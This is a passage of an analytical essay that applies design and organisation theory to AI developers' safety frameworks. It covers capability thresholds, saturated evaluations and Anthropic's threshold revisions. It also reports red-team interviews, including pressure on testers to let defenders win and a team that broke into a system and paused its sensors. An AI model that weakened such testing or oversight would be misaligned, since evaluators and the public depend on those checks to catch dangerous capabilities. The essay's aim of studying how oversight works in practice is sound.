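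Practitioners who start with the same information may not be solving the same problem. Schön and his colleague William Porter gave several architects the outline of a branch library with six possible entrances, and asked them to write guidelines for other architects. Within seconds, one of them divided the entrances into simple ones at the ends and difficult ones in the middle, and all his later advice depended on that division. Another saw three separate rooms around a central space, and worried about how to connect them. Partway through, he realised he could also see the outline as two L shapes back to back, which gave him a different problem. A third noticed, while sketching how a visitor would approach, that one wall was five feet longer than the others. This difference became central to her plan, though some of the other architects never noticed it.

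It is also hard to work out someone's rule by watching what they do. In a game that Schön ran with toy bricks, one player built something according to a private rule and another had to continue it without talking. In one round, a computer scientist was trying to get odd, diagonal angles, but the architect who continued his structure thought the wheels were the point and added more of them. This is only one example, but it illustrates why a theory-in-use is generally hard to infer, since the same conduct usually fits more than one rule.

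### Cross on problems that designers cannot fully define

Nigel Cross published "Designerly Ways of Knowing" in the journal *Design Studies* in 1982. He wanted schools to teach design to everyone, alongside the sciences and the humanities, so he needed to show that it was a distinct kind of knowledge. The article *Delightful Phrase* asks whether designerly ways of knowing really exist. It identifies the key to Cross's argument as a sentence where he claims that design has its own subject matter, its own kind of knowledge and its own methods of discovery.

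Cross thought that designers mostly deal with ill-defined problems, in which the person solving the problem doesn't have all the necessary information and never could. More analysis therefore can't guarantee a correct answer, and a designer who waits to understand the problem completely will never produce anything. Instead, designers propose a solution early and use it to learn what the problem is. For example, a designer can show a drawing of a kitchen to a client who can't describe what they want, and often learn what they need from their objections.

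Cross's main evidence for this solution-focused strategy was an experiment that Bryan Lawson, a British researcher trained in architecture and psychology, published in 1979. Lawson gave the same puzzle to advanced students of architecture and of science. They had to cover a rectangular plan with blocks whose sides were red or blue, showing as much of one colour as possible around the outside. They had more blocks than they needed, and a hidden rule determined which combinations were allowed. The students could submit an arrangement to find out whether it was acceptable.

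The science students tended to try many combinations quickly, whatever the colour, to discover Lawson's rule. Once they knew it, they looked for the best arrangement it allowed. The architecture students tended to start with the arrangement that showed the most of the required colour. If the rule excluded that one, they tried the next best until they found one that was allowed, which they could do without learning the rule.

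Lawson repeated the experiment with school pupils and with students just starting to study architecture. Both groups did worse and neither had a consistent strategy, which suggests that people acquire these strategies during their education. The experiment is weaker evidence about real design work, because Lawson's puzzle was well defined, with one fixed rule and one fixed measure of success. An architect's client may change their mind about both. Lawson did find that people with different training can deal with an unknown rule in different ways, and that one of those ways leaves them with an acceptable result but little idea of why it is acceptable.

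Cross also held that much of what designers know is visual or built into objects. People can learn from an axe how to split wood without understanding mechanics or the structure of timber. Designers learn from objects in the same way. They also think by drawing, which lets them turn abstract requirements into shapes they can look at and change. Such knowledge is hard to put into a written procedure.

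Kees Dorst and Cross later studied how a problem changes during design work. For their 2001 paper, nine experienced industrial designers each worked alone for about two and a half hours, thinking aloud, on a system for dealing with litter on Dutch trains. The designers would find something interesting in the information they had, develop part of a solution around it, and then see the problem differently. They did not fully define the problem before looking for a solution. One idea was to handle newspapers separately from the rest of the litter, which meant the problem was no longer where to put a better bin.

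Dorst and Cross called this process co-evolution. As designers revise their solutions, the standard they use to judge them also changes, partly because of the solutions they have tried. Dalsgaard (2014), in *Pragmatism and Design Thinking*, treats co-evolution as one of the field's central ideas, along with Schön's point that naming and framing the problem is often among the first major challenges of a project.

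This can be a way of learning, but research has also found that designers become attached to their early ideas. When they run into difficulties, they may change the goals or constraints to avoid abandoning the main concept and starting again. Someone who sees only the requirements before and after may be unable to tell whether the designer found a better definition of the problem or changed it to save a favourite solution. In his review of the research, Cross is fairly optimistic and concludes that experienced designers' intuitive behaviour is often highly appropriate to the task, even though it looks "unprincipled" in theory.

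### Stolterman on methods

In 1991 Erik Stolterman published a study in which he interviewed designers of information systems about how they worked and what they thought of the methods that researchers had developed for them. He found that they had clear ideas about good design work, and that these often differed from the assumptions behind the methods. The title of his Swedish doctoral thesis from the same year refers to the "hidden rationality" of design work. Designers who ignored a method might have had good reasons that its developers had not considered.

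Stolterman (2008), in *The Nature of Design Practice and Implications for Interaction Design Research*, tries to explain why methods fit practice so badly. He starts from a survey by Yvonne Rogers in which 85% of practitioners said they relied mainly on their own intuition and experience to interpret their data. He thinks researchers borrowed methods from science, which deals with a different sort of complexity.

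Stolterman defines design complexity as the complexity a designer experiences when facing a design situation. The designer has endless possible sources of information about what people want, what the technology allows and what may change, and has to decide which to use and when to stop looking. Because this complexity is an experience, nobody can measure it objectively, and a situation that overwhelms a beginner may seem simple to a more practiced designer.

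A scientist can make a complex subject manageable by isolating one variable, studying it for as many years as it takes, and leaving the rest to other people. A designer has limited time and has to deliver something whole. In Stolterman's example, the designer of a music player cannot work on its shape and ignore how it functions. Designers also make a particular thing for particular people, whereas scientists look for knowledge that holds everywhere. A system that works well in one organisation can fail in another, and following the agreed method does not excuse the failure. Stolterman thinks we should judge science largely by how well researchers followed proper methods, but judge a design by its results.

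In the paper's best-known phrase, Stolterman writes that designers can be "prepared-for-action but not guided-in-action", meaning that no detailed set of prescribed steps can direct them while they work. He offers this as a summary of what most of the design theorists he discusses believe. Education can prepare designers for a complex situation by building up a stock of examples, training their eye for quality and having others criticise their work, but it can't determine what they should do next once they are in that situation. He still considers some methods useful, such as prototypes, scenarios and storyboards, because they have a clear purpose and leave the designer to decide when and how to use them.

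Stolterman also expects discipline from designers. A good designer works on several alternatives at once, moves back and forth between the details and the whole, and makes their judgements "visible and open for critique". He accepts that more rigorous methods can help with some kinds of design, especially complex technological systems that have to be reliable. This concession means that his argument against step-by-step procedures is strongest for work like designing a website, where mistakes do little harm and people find them quickly. He believes that a design can be finally judged only in use and over time, but that test alone would not be enough for a dam.

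### Two objections

Michael Eraut, who studied professional learning, argued in 1995 that Schön had neglected time. A teacher in a crowded classroom may have seconds to react, which leaves little time for any kind of reflection. An architect with three weeks can think carefully, but this looks like ordinary deliberation, and it is unclear why it needs a special name. Eraut also thought that many of Schön's cases were poor evidence for reflection-in-action. Quist, for example, is teaching a student, which involves explaining himself, rather than designing a school under pressure.

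In his 1983 book, Schön calls the period in which a person can still make a difference to the situation the "action-present", and says it may last for minutes or months. In an interview in *Bringing Design to Software* (1996), he separates reflection during the work from pausing to "stop and think" about what has been done so far, which many people would call deliberation. The distinction helps, but if the action-present can last for months, almost any change of mind during a project counts as reflection-in-action, and the term no longer identifies a particular mental process. It can still usefully describe a sequence in which a person acts, is surprised by the result, and then changes the problem as well as the solution.

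Eraut's point about evidence is harder to answer. Schön and Wiggins admit that they inferred Petra's categories of thought from what she said, and that they may be mistaken because a transcript like hers is "slender evidence". Schön also thought that Quist's skill might hide how designers learn by trial and error, since Quist never visibly makes a mistake. Dorst and Cross's study helps because it used nine experienced designers and no teacher, although people may reason differently when they have to think aloud. The popularity of Schön's ideas is weak evidence that they are right. Ullmark (2011), in *Research and Design Practice*, observes that design researchers had treated Schön's two main books as a self-evident platform and had discussed the ideas without fundamentally questioning them.

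Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, raises a different kind of objection. Ball and Christensen's *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition* (2019) describes him as one of those who wanted to establish a science of design in the 1960s by modelling how people solve problems. He thought of problem solving as a search through possible states of affairs, and of an ill-defined problem as a series of well-defined ones. In a 1973 paper he applied this to an architect who has only a vague idea of the house they will design. The architect's memory supplies further requirements as the work goes on, and at any moment they are working on a smaller problem that is clear enough to solve.

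In 1993 Alonso Vera and Simon defended this approach against theories of situated action, which hold that people mostly respond to their circumstances rather than carry out a plan already in their heads. They were mainly answering researchers such as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, but their argument also applies to Schön. They held that a system that works with symbols can do everything these theories describe. It can start with a rough plan, observe what happens, store a description of it and use that description to choose its next action. They also argued that some of the programs their opponents had built to act without symbols did use them. On this view, Quist's conversation with the slope is a search that uses feedback.

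Schön's 1992 paper, written before their article, contains a reply. He distinguishes a program that produces designs as good as a person's from one that produces them in the way a person does. A successful program of the first kind would be no evidence of how people design. A program of the second kind would have to construct the problem as well as search for a solution. Schön thought that proponents of the search model had skipped constructing the problem, which is the hard part, by giving the program the relevant objects and relationships at the start. In his terms, this is another case of historical revisionism. Simon could answer that a program might also search for better ways to describe its problem, and Schön's examples don't rule this out. Schön also believed it might be fundamentally difficult to program a computer to see marks on a page as a figure, but computers have since become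 far better at that.

Vera and Simon are probably right that everything in the Quist example could be modelled symbolically. This weakens any claim that skilled judgement is mysterious, or that nobody could write down how it works, but it weakens the observations themselves much less. If Quist was searching, he changed what he was searching for as he went, and a list of requirements from before he started would not have predicted what he accepted.

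### Four predictions for AI developers

Applying these theories to AI developers' release decisions is an inference that could be wrong. A design team can usually redraw a result it dislikes, but a company can't take back model weights it has published. Executives also have something to gain from approving a release, whereas Quist had nothing to gain from approving Petra's plan. Still, the theories lead to four predictions that outsiders can check against what companies publish.

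If developers reason like the designers in these studies, they will change test cut-offs, threshold definitions or safeguard standards after seeing how a model performs, and sometimes because of it. Developers who follow their frameworks as written will instead set the criteria before testing and apply any changes only to later models. Comparing the dates of policy revisions and test results can help show which happened. A shift could mean that staff learned a test was poor, or that they were protecting a release they had already planned. The direction of the changes can help distinguish these explanations, because staff who are learning should sometimes make the standard stricter for the model they are testing.

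If developers reason like designers, we should also see them reframe the problem when a model gets close to a threshold. They might start by asking whether the model passes a certain test, and end by asking whether it would help a real attacker, or whether it adds much to what other companies' models can already do. This counts as reframing only if the question that decided the matter differs from the one set out in the framework. Anthropic's choice of stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 isn't a clear example, because the company asked whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, and its policy already required staff to ask that.

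If the design theories describe how AI developers decide, qualitative impressions would carry weight. Companies would cite expert testers' comments, or their own staff's sense of how a model behaves, as reasons for a decision, and would sometimes treat models with similar scores differently. However, frameworks often allow this, as OpenAI's does, so a decision based partly on impressions can be within the rules. A case where impressions outweighed a clear numerical result would be stronger evidence for the design theories.

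Finally, the written account should be tidier than the work it describes. This prediction is the hardest to test, because the written account is often the only one, and a tidy process would also produce a tidy report. Testing it requires a second account, from someone else or from another time. Anthropic's two accounts of its move to ASL-3 allow such a comparison, and the system card is the tidier of the two.

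A company that adopted its framework only for appearances might also show all four patterns. It could loosen its criteria for commercial reasons, redefine the question when the answer was inconvenient, cite impressions because nobody can check them, and tidy up the record afterwards. But in the design studies, practitioners can discover that they are wrong. Petra gave up on fitting her building to the slope because the drawing didn't work. The most informative decisions are therefore those in which the company changed its plans after an unwelcome result.

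## What studies found when stated methods were compared with practice

Schön had to guess at Quist's rules from what Quist said and drew, because architects rarely work from a written procedure. Software developers often have one, and the inventors of software methods have published detailed sequences of steps since the 1970s. Researchers have gone into companies to find out whether anyone follows these steps. Most of their studies are small and none concerns a safety framework, but they come closest to testing what happens to a process model when people have to use it.

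### Designers kept the tools and dropped the steps

In the 1980s, textbooks generally told software designers to work from the top down, first deciding on a program's overall structure and then dividing it into smaller and smaller parts until each was simple enough to write. Raymonde Guindon compared this advice with practice in a 1990 paper. She analysed recordings of three experienced designers, who each spent about two hours thinking aloud while designing software to control a group of lifts.

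The three designers Guindon studied did not keep to the top-down order. While working on the overall structure, they would see how to solve some small part, work it out in detail, and discover a requirement they had missed. Guindon argued that this happened because the problem is too poorly defined early in a project for anyone to know the right way to divide it, not because the designers had bad habits. In her view, top-down work suits the special case in which the designer already knows how to divide the problem. A study of three people working alone on an exercise can't establish how most designers work, but it casts doubt on the idea that skilled designers naturally follow the textbook method.

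Bansler and Bødker (1993), in *A Reappraisal of Structured Analysis*, studied Structured Analysis inside companies. It was then by far the most widely used method in Denmark for developing business software, such as systems for banks and insurers. Its main tool is the data flow diagram, which maps where information enters an organisation, what happens to it and where it ends up. In the original version of the method, the designer makes four complete models in order. If a bank wants to automate loan applications, the first model describes what the clerks physically do, including which forms they copy. The second reduces this to its logical function, such as comparing income with the size of the loan. The third is a logical model of the new system, and the fourth is a physical model that divides the work between people and machines.

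Bansler and Bødker interviewed nine designers in three Danish data-processing departments, all in companies that used the method extensively. The designers used some of its tools, especially the diagrams, and combined them with other tools, but did not follow the prescribed procedure. The study was small and exploratory, and it relied on designers' accounts of their own work, though designers have little reason to invent departures from their employer's official method.

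The procedure also gave the least help where designers needed it most. Tom DeMarco, one of the method's originators, offered only vague guidelines for turning a physical model into a logical one, and none for getting from the logic of the current system to the logic of the new one, which is the step where someone has to think of the new system. Edward Yourdon, its other main developer, later advised designers to shorten or skip the model of the current physical system, because it took so long that impatient clients might cancel the project.

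Safety frameworks have a similar gap. Developers describe their tests and reports in some detail. A few named people then decide whether the evidence is good enough, but the frameworks give much less guidance on how they should decide. If AI developers behave like the Danish designers, which is only an inference, they will keep the tests, the reports and the vocabulary of thresholds, but not follow the order in which these are supposed to lead to a decision.

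Stolterman discusses a survey by Yvonne Rogers that found a similar pattern among designers of interactive technology. Nearly all used scenarios, storyboards, prototypes and interviews. Only 8% used software engineering methods, 10% used experiments and 5% used guidelines. Many knew the main theories in their field but didn't apply them, though they did borrow individual concepts.

*The fiction of methodological development* (Nandhakumar and Avison, 1999), a field study of developers in one large organisation, argued that people there treated traditional methodologies mainly as "a necessary fiction to present an image of control", or as a status symbol. The methods were too mechanical to help much in organising a developer's day, which regularly called for improvised solutions that nobody could have planned.

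Professional habits, established routines and the expectation that colleagues would work together appeared to influence the developers more than the methodology did. An AI developer whose staff had strong shared norms could likewise make careful decisions while mostly ignoring its framework. Outsiders would find this hard to verify, and the norms could change without anyone announcing it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were appealing to such norms.

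### Two descriptions of the same work

Dorst and Dijkhuis (1995), in *Comparing paradigms for describing design activity*, applied the two main descriptions of design to the same recorded industrial design work. These were Simon's rational problem solving, which treats design as a search for a solution to a given problem, and Schön's reflective practice. The researchers were particularly interested in how closely each description matched the activity as the designers experienced it.

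Each description fits only some of what designers do. Dorst's later paper, *The Problem of Design Problems*, concludes that rational problem solving describes the work well when facts and fixed requirements determine how the designer should understand the problem. Reflective practice describes it better when designers have to impose their own structure and priorities, as they often do while working out the basic concept. Most design problems have parts of both kinds. For example, the designer of a train's litter bins can't change the width of the aisle, but has to decide whether newspapers count as litter.

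Dorst also explains why a project's written record might look more rational than the thinking behind it. Designers who have to justify their decisions to clients or managers may still form their ideas subjectively, but they present them as explicit requirements and evaluate them openly. Groups need more of these explicit statements than individuals do, and multidisciplinary groups need even more. Dorst calls this objectivity an "artificial construction", but he doesn't regard it as a pretence, because people settle the statements through negotiation and everyone then has to deal with them as part of the situation.

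By this reasoning, an AI developer would write down plenty of explicit criteria no matter how its executives think, because it has to coordinate many departments and answer to regulators. The existence of these criteria is therefore poor evidence of how the company makes decisions. The criteria may still influence later decisions, because colleagues can hold each other to a number they have agreed on.

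In "Understanding Interaction Design Practices" (2011), Goodman, Stolterman and Wakkary argued that researchers should study designers' everyday work directly. They used short scenes from an observational study of commercial designers to illustrate how poorly academic research matched that work. They wanted researchers to develop theories that practitioners would recognise as descriptions of what they do. The scenes don't test this argument, since the paper doesn't measure how often designers depart from any particular method.

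Paul Ralph, a software engineering researcher, later compared rival theories of design on a much larger scale. In one of them, the function-behaviour-structure theory, designers work fairly methodically from what a system is for, to how it should behave, to how its parts fit together. In Ralph's own theory, people move in any order between making sense of the situation, revising their understanding of it together with their idea of the solution, and building the software. For a study published in 2016, he surveyed more than 1,300 software developers about points on which the theories differ, and added four case studies. The survey and the case studies both fit his theory better.

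The survey's size is an advantage over studies of three or nine people. But Ralph was testing his own theory, and the respondents were describing their own work, which Schön thought skilled people do badly. The case studies reduce this second problem. Even if Ralph is right about software developers in general, few of them work under a rule requiring senior approval before they can continue, and his results don't show what such a rule would change.

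### Stage-Gate and its missing teeth

Manufacturers have used rules of that kind for decades. Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on product development, introduced the Stage-Gate model in the 1980s, and many large companies adopted some version of it. It is the industrial method most similar to a staged safety framework.

Suppose a company wants to sell a quieter vacuum cleaner. A team spends a few weeks on a preliminary study of the market and the engineering, then presents its findings at a gate, a meeting of senior managers who control the people and money the project needs. The managers compare the findings with criteria they set earlier and decide whether to continue the project, stop it, pause it or request more work. If they continue it, they pay only for the next stage, a detailed business case. Further gates come before development, testing and launch. Each stage usually costs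 more than the last, so the company makes its largest investments only after reducing some of the uncertainty.

Cooper based the model on research into why new products succeed or fail, and he meant it as a prescription. In a 2008 update on the model in the *Journal of Product Innovation Management*, he complained that managers at many companies held the gate meetings but almost never stopped a project. At what he called hollow gates, managers approved a project without assigning anyone to work on it. Senior executives' favourite projects could avoid proper scrutiny. By his figures, only about a third of companies had rigorous gates throughout the process.

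Cooper blamed the companies for applying the model badly, but he sold advice on how to apply it, so he had a reason to prefer that explanation. If most companies that adopt a procedure can't make it work as intended, the procedure may be too demanding. Cooper also objected to the common view of Stage-Gate as a rigid sequence, because teams were supposed to repeat work and overlap activities within a stage. Stage-Gate is therefore compatible with the kind of design work Guindon observed, as long as somebody makes a real decision at the end of each stage.

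A safety framework has equivalents for most parts of Cooper's gate system. The reports on a model's abilities are what the team brings to the gate, the thresholds are the criteria, and the chief executive and other named officials are the gatekeepers. But AI developers have less incentive to enforce the gates. A manufacturer saves its own money by stopping a bad vacuum cleaner, while an AI developer that stops a dangerous model gives up revenue, and most of the people it protects are outside the company. Cooper also put a gate before each major expense, but by the time staff test a finished model, the developer has already paid to train it. If companies struggle to enforce gates that serve their commercial interests, they probably find safety gates no easier to enforce.

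One important reason safety gates might influence decisions is that most require the company to add protections before proceeding, as with Anthropic's move to ASL-3, rather than abandon the model. Executives can accept that. If gates do influence decisions, we should expect many approvals with expensive conditions, and at least a few models that the company delayed, restricted or sent back for more work. An unbroken series of approvals on the planned dates, with no expensive conditions, would be strong evidence against that influence. A series of approvals alone would not, because staff who know the criteria may fix the problems before the meeting.

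### Faking a rational process

Some people accept that nobody follows the stated process but think companies should document their work as if they had followed it. David Parnas and Paul Clements, computer scientists who had worked on rewriting the flight software of a US Navy aircraft, made this argument in 1986 in "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It".

In "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" (1986), Parnas and Clements argued that no real project could derive each decision from the requirements, because clients don't know exactly what they want. Designers also learn many of the relevant facts only while building the system, and some of those facts force them to go back. People can't keep all the details in mind without making mistakes, and requirements change for outside reasons. Designers also bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, or reuse old software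 to save money, when a fresh analysis would have led to a different design.

Parnas and Clements nevertheless wanted teams to try to follow an ideal process. It gives designers on a large project some idea of what to do next, and trying to follow it brings them closer to a rational design than improvising does. If every project in an organisation aims at the same process, people can move between projects more easily and outsiders can review the work. Managers can also measure progress by comparing the documents that exist with those the process requires.

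The team fakes the process in its documentation, writing the documents that the ideal process would have produced, in the order it would have produced them. It records any question it can't yet settle as open. If it later discovers a mistake, it corrects the original document and everything that depends on it, so a new reader sees a consistent justification for the final design rather than a record of false starts. Parnas and Clements compared this with mathematics, where people publish a polished proof that may look different from the first one they found. Nobody considers the published proof dishonest, because readers can check every step.

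They also wanted the reconstruction to include the alternatives the team had considered and why it had rejected them, though not the order of events. Without this record, someone maintaining the software years later might waste time on an idea the original designers had already tried, or undo a decision without understanding its purpose.

This is an attractive model for a safety framework, and it would make some of the criticism of such frameworks irrelevant. If Anthropic's risk reports are reconstructions, for instance, the order in which executives became convinced matters less than whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Developers who work this way should publish reports that name the serious alternatives and give enough evidence for an outsider to check the reasoning, and they should correct any errors they find. Evidence against this reading would include conclusions that don't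 follow from the reported tests, or an insider's account of a major option that the report left out. Internal records showing that the decision followed the order the framework prescribes would also count against it, because there would be nothing to reconstruct.

The comparison is weakest on what readers need. An engineer who maintains a program needs to know why it is built as it is, but rarely cares whether the designer thought of the reasons before making the design choices. A regulator may care a great deal, because if executives fixed a launch date and then looked for an argument that the model was safe, they would have had a strong motive to stop looking for problems, even though each step of the argument might be valid. Readers of a safety report can't detect from the page alone that a test was never run, the way a mathematician's readers can detect a bad proof.

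### Plans as resources

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman questioned the assumption that people carry out plans step by step. Her example is someone about to canoe down a series of rapids. They may study the water from above and decide to keep left, pass between two rocks and then move hard to the right. Once in the water, they have to respond to the current with whatever skill they have, and the plan can't specify how. The plan is still worth making because it helps put them in a good position to use that skill.

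Suchman's main evidence came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and the system compared users' actions with that plan to work out what they were doing and choose the next instruction. But it could detect only a few things, such as a button press or an open cover. If users made a mistake that happened to produce the expected signal, the system moved on to the next instruction. They could then get some way into the job before realising anything was wrong, although a person standing beside them would often have seen the problem at once.

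These were beginners using an unfamiliar machine, so their situation was very different from that of executives using a framework they approved themselves. However, the copier illustrates a risk of any procedure that relies on a few fixed signals. A test score can be in the expected range for the wrong reason, for example because the testers failed to draw out what the model could do, and people following the procedure will then continue without noticing the problem.

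On Suchman's account, a safety framework could be very useful even if nobody can derive a decision from it. It would direct people's attention to certain dangers, give them time to prepare, and provide terms for arguing about an unexpected result. If so, we would expect staff to use the framework heavily before a decision and in disputes, but sometimes to treat models with similar scores differently for reasons particular to each model. We would also expect most departures from the framework to occur in surprising cases.

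This interpretation is hard to refute, because a supporter can describe both following a plan and departing from it as ways of using it. It is worth testing only if some evidence could count against it. It would be wrong if a company's executives applied a threshold mechanically even though everyone involved thought the result was mistaken, because the rule would then have determined their action. It would also be wrong if the decision-makers never consulted the framework and staff added the references to it later.

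### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different explanation for why organisations keep procedures they don't follow. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), they argued that many formal structures are based less on the needs of the work than on widely shared beliefs about which departments, qualifications and procedures a properly run organisation should have. An organisation that conforms to these beliefs looks legitimate, which helps it get money and staff and protects it from blame if something goes wrong.

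Approved procedures may get in the way of the work or contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations dealt with this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily work depart from it. Organisations avoid conflict between the two by defining their goals vaguely, leaving the details to professionals and avoiding close inspection. The people involved assume that they are all acting in good faith, and often they are. Decoupling can help the work, since staff who ignore an unsuitable rule may know better than the people who wrote it.

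Their article is a theory supported by examples, such as schools and hospitals, so it doesn't establish how common decoupling is. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study of people who test AI systems by attacking them, uses a distinction between two kinds of decoupling from the organisation theorists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. For instance, a company might run every test in its framework on time and still learn little about whether its model is dangerous.

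Means-ends decoupling is particularly likely where results are hard to measure, as they are for efforts to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. The theory predicts that organisations in this position will develop ever more complicated internal structures, keep reforming them, and divert resources from their main goals. A safety framework that grew longer with each version while the company's protection against attack stayed the same would fit this prediction, as would a report that took up the time of the people who were supposed to fix the problems it described.

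If safety frameworks are decoupled from practice in the first sense, we should see companies adopting them mainly when outsiders expect it, and the texts should resemble one another even where the companies' models and risks differ. We should also see safety staff having little influence over launches, and companies resisting inspection of anything except their paperwork. The overlap METR found between frameworks is only weak evidence of decoupling, because developers facing the same dangers might sensibly copy one another.

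Work that took substantial effort and that outsiders could not have seen would be evidence against policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization doesn't follow its stated policy. Karnofsky's account of the work behind Anthropic's classifiers is evidence of this kind, though it covers only one policy at one company. It is weaker evidence against means-ends decoupling, in which an organization follows a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, because he wasn't sure the effort was worthwhile.

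### What AI testers reported

The nearest evidence from AI companies comes from Ren and colleagues' interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the other fifteen lasted 46 minutes on average. Of those fifteen people, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two for outside testing firms, two on government projects and five as university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

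Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. By then, any serious finding meant expensive changes and perhaps a delay. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester and his colleagues, who were testing weather prediction software, broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied it. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for promotion, but when it became clear that the defenders could not repair the flaw, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

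In both cases, the company held the test and then tried to influence the result. This fits both decoupling and Cooper's complaint about gates without teeth. The red teams were in a weak position to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team was made up of four part-time interns.

Several participants described testing that mostly checked whether a system would produce banned words. One worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single out her company because violations were common in the industry. She said it would avoid coming last on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least" compliant. She thought the safest company would give its customers a worse product, and that the second least compliant could still avoid attention.

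She was one engineer describing one company, and Ren and colleagues also found people who took the work seriously. A team testing an AI system for psychological therapy arranged for a human counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress, because they felt responsible for the people helping with the test.

Little of this transfers directly to the decisions that safety frameworks govern. The participants tested products such as a virtual clothes-fitting app, a bot that commented on social media posts and an educational product for schools, and they were mostly looking for offensive or misleading content. A frontier developer's testers check whether a model will help with biological weapons, usually with more money and more senior support. The researchers interviewed testers, not the executives who decided what to do with the results. They also did not compare each company's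 written safety policy with its conduct, so the study can't establish how often companies broke their own rules.

The timing problem seems the most likely to carry over to frontier AI, because it doesn't depend on the kind of product. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, so that testers find flaws while developers can still change the design cheaply and have less reason to resent the findings. A frontier developer that waits until a model is finished will have spent far more than the makers of a clothes-fitting app, and its executives will learn about a dangerous ability when they have the most to lose by acting on it.

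## Do capability thresholds settle the question, or does judgement?

A threshold can settle a release decision only if somebody can tell whether the model has reached it. Developers define most thresholds by what could happen, such as a novice making a weapon with the model's help, and nobody can safely test that directly. Staff instead use substitutes, including question sets, simulated tasks and trials with volunteers. If developers decide by thresholds, these results should usually settle the matter, and executives should only have to confirm it. If they use the framework as one resource for skilled judgement, the results should at some point stop helping, and a few named people should have to decide without them.

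### Ruling out and ruling in

A rule-out test is one that any model with the dangerous ability would pass, so failing it is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Passing it proves little, just as passing a written driving test doesn't show that someone can drive. A rule-in test is one that only a model with the ability would pass, so passing it is strong evidence of danger, but failing it is weak evidence of safety.

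Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a new model has some ability, and any model with the ability would pass the test. If only one in ten models without the ability would also pass, a pass raises the probability to about 53%. If nine in ten would, a pass raises it only to about 11%. A failure would still rule out the ability, but models no longer fail. Evaluators call such a test saturated. Unless they also have a good rule-in test, they can show neither that the model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

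Anthropic's two long virology tasks have two cutoff scores, 50% and 80%, each with its own purpose. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task and 90% on the coronavirus task. But Claude Opus 4 had earlier scored above the upper cutoff on one task, and that had not settled the question. When Claude Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% in April 2026, Anthropic called 80% a benchmark of "notable capability" and wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold.

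### Biology

By early 2026, Claude models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly. Experts had averaged 22% on a set of virology questions with images, while Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but that these tests were not enough to show it was high. A model can answer questions about the published science correctly and still be little help to a beginner whose cells keep dying.

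The obvious next step is to test whether a model helps beginners in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind and reported that the evidence remained ambiguous, and that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Anthropic did not name the trial, but one published the same month fits the description it gave. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Roughly four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) and five in the internet group (about 6.6%) completed the core steps.

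The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have somewhat reduced that chance or more than doubled it. So few people finished the whole process that the trial could hardly have detected even a large effect on it. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

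Trials on paper are faster. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. The company had said that an average below 4.5 such mistakes would be an important sign of growing ability. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, above both thresholds. People using Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3, below the old threshold but well above the new one.

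The change was reasonable, since a protocol with four fatal mistakes doesn't work. Anthropic also published the new line before it reported the Mythos result. But the average had already fallen from 8.4 with Opus 4 to 5.6 with Opus 4.5, so the company could see that models were approaching the old line. The design studies predict this kind of revision, but a company protecting its future releases might make it too.

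Anthropic also had to interpret its threshold for novel weapons. In April 2026 the threshold covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made such people more productive. It rejected that reading because it had intended the threshold for a much larger change, like having continuous access to a world-leading expert.

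The evidence was fairly clear by that standard. More than a dozen specialists tried to plan an attack with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have considered 4s from at least a third of them a meaningful sign, but none gave a 4. The company rewrote the threshold in May, and when it assessed Claude Opus 5 in July, it asked whether a model could substitute for the scarce specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic used the test results to help decide the case, but only after people had decided what the threshold meant.

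### Automated research before Mythos Preview

Anthropic's judgements about automated AI research relied even less on tests. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

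In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of small research tasks. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the capability threshold, but it scored 0.604. A score above 0.6 meant only that staff should look more closely, so the company surveyed 18 employees, most of them from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own work.

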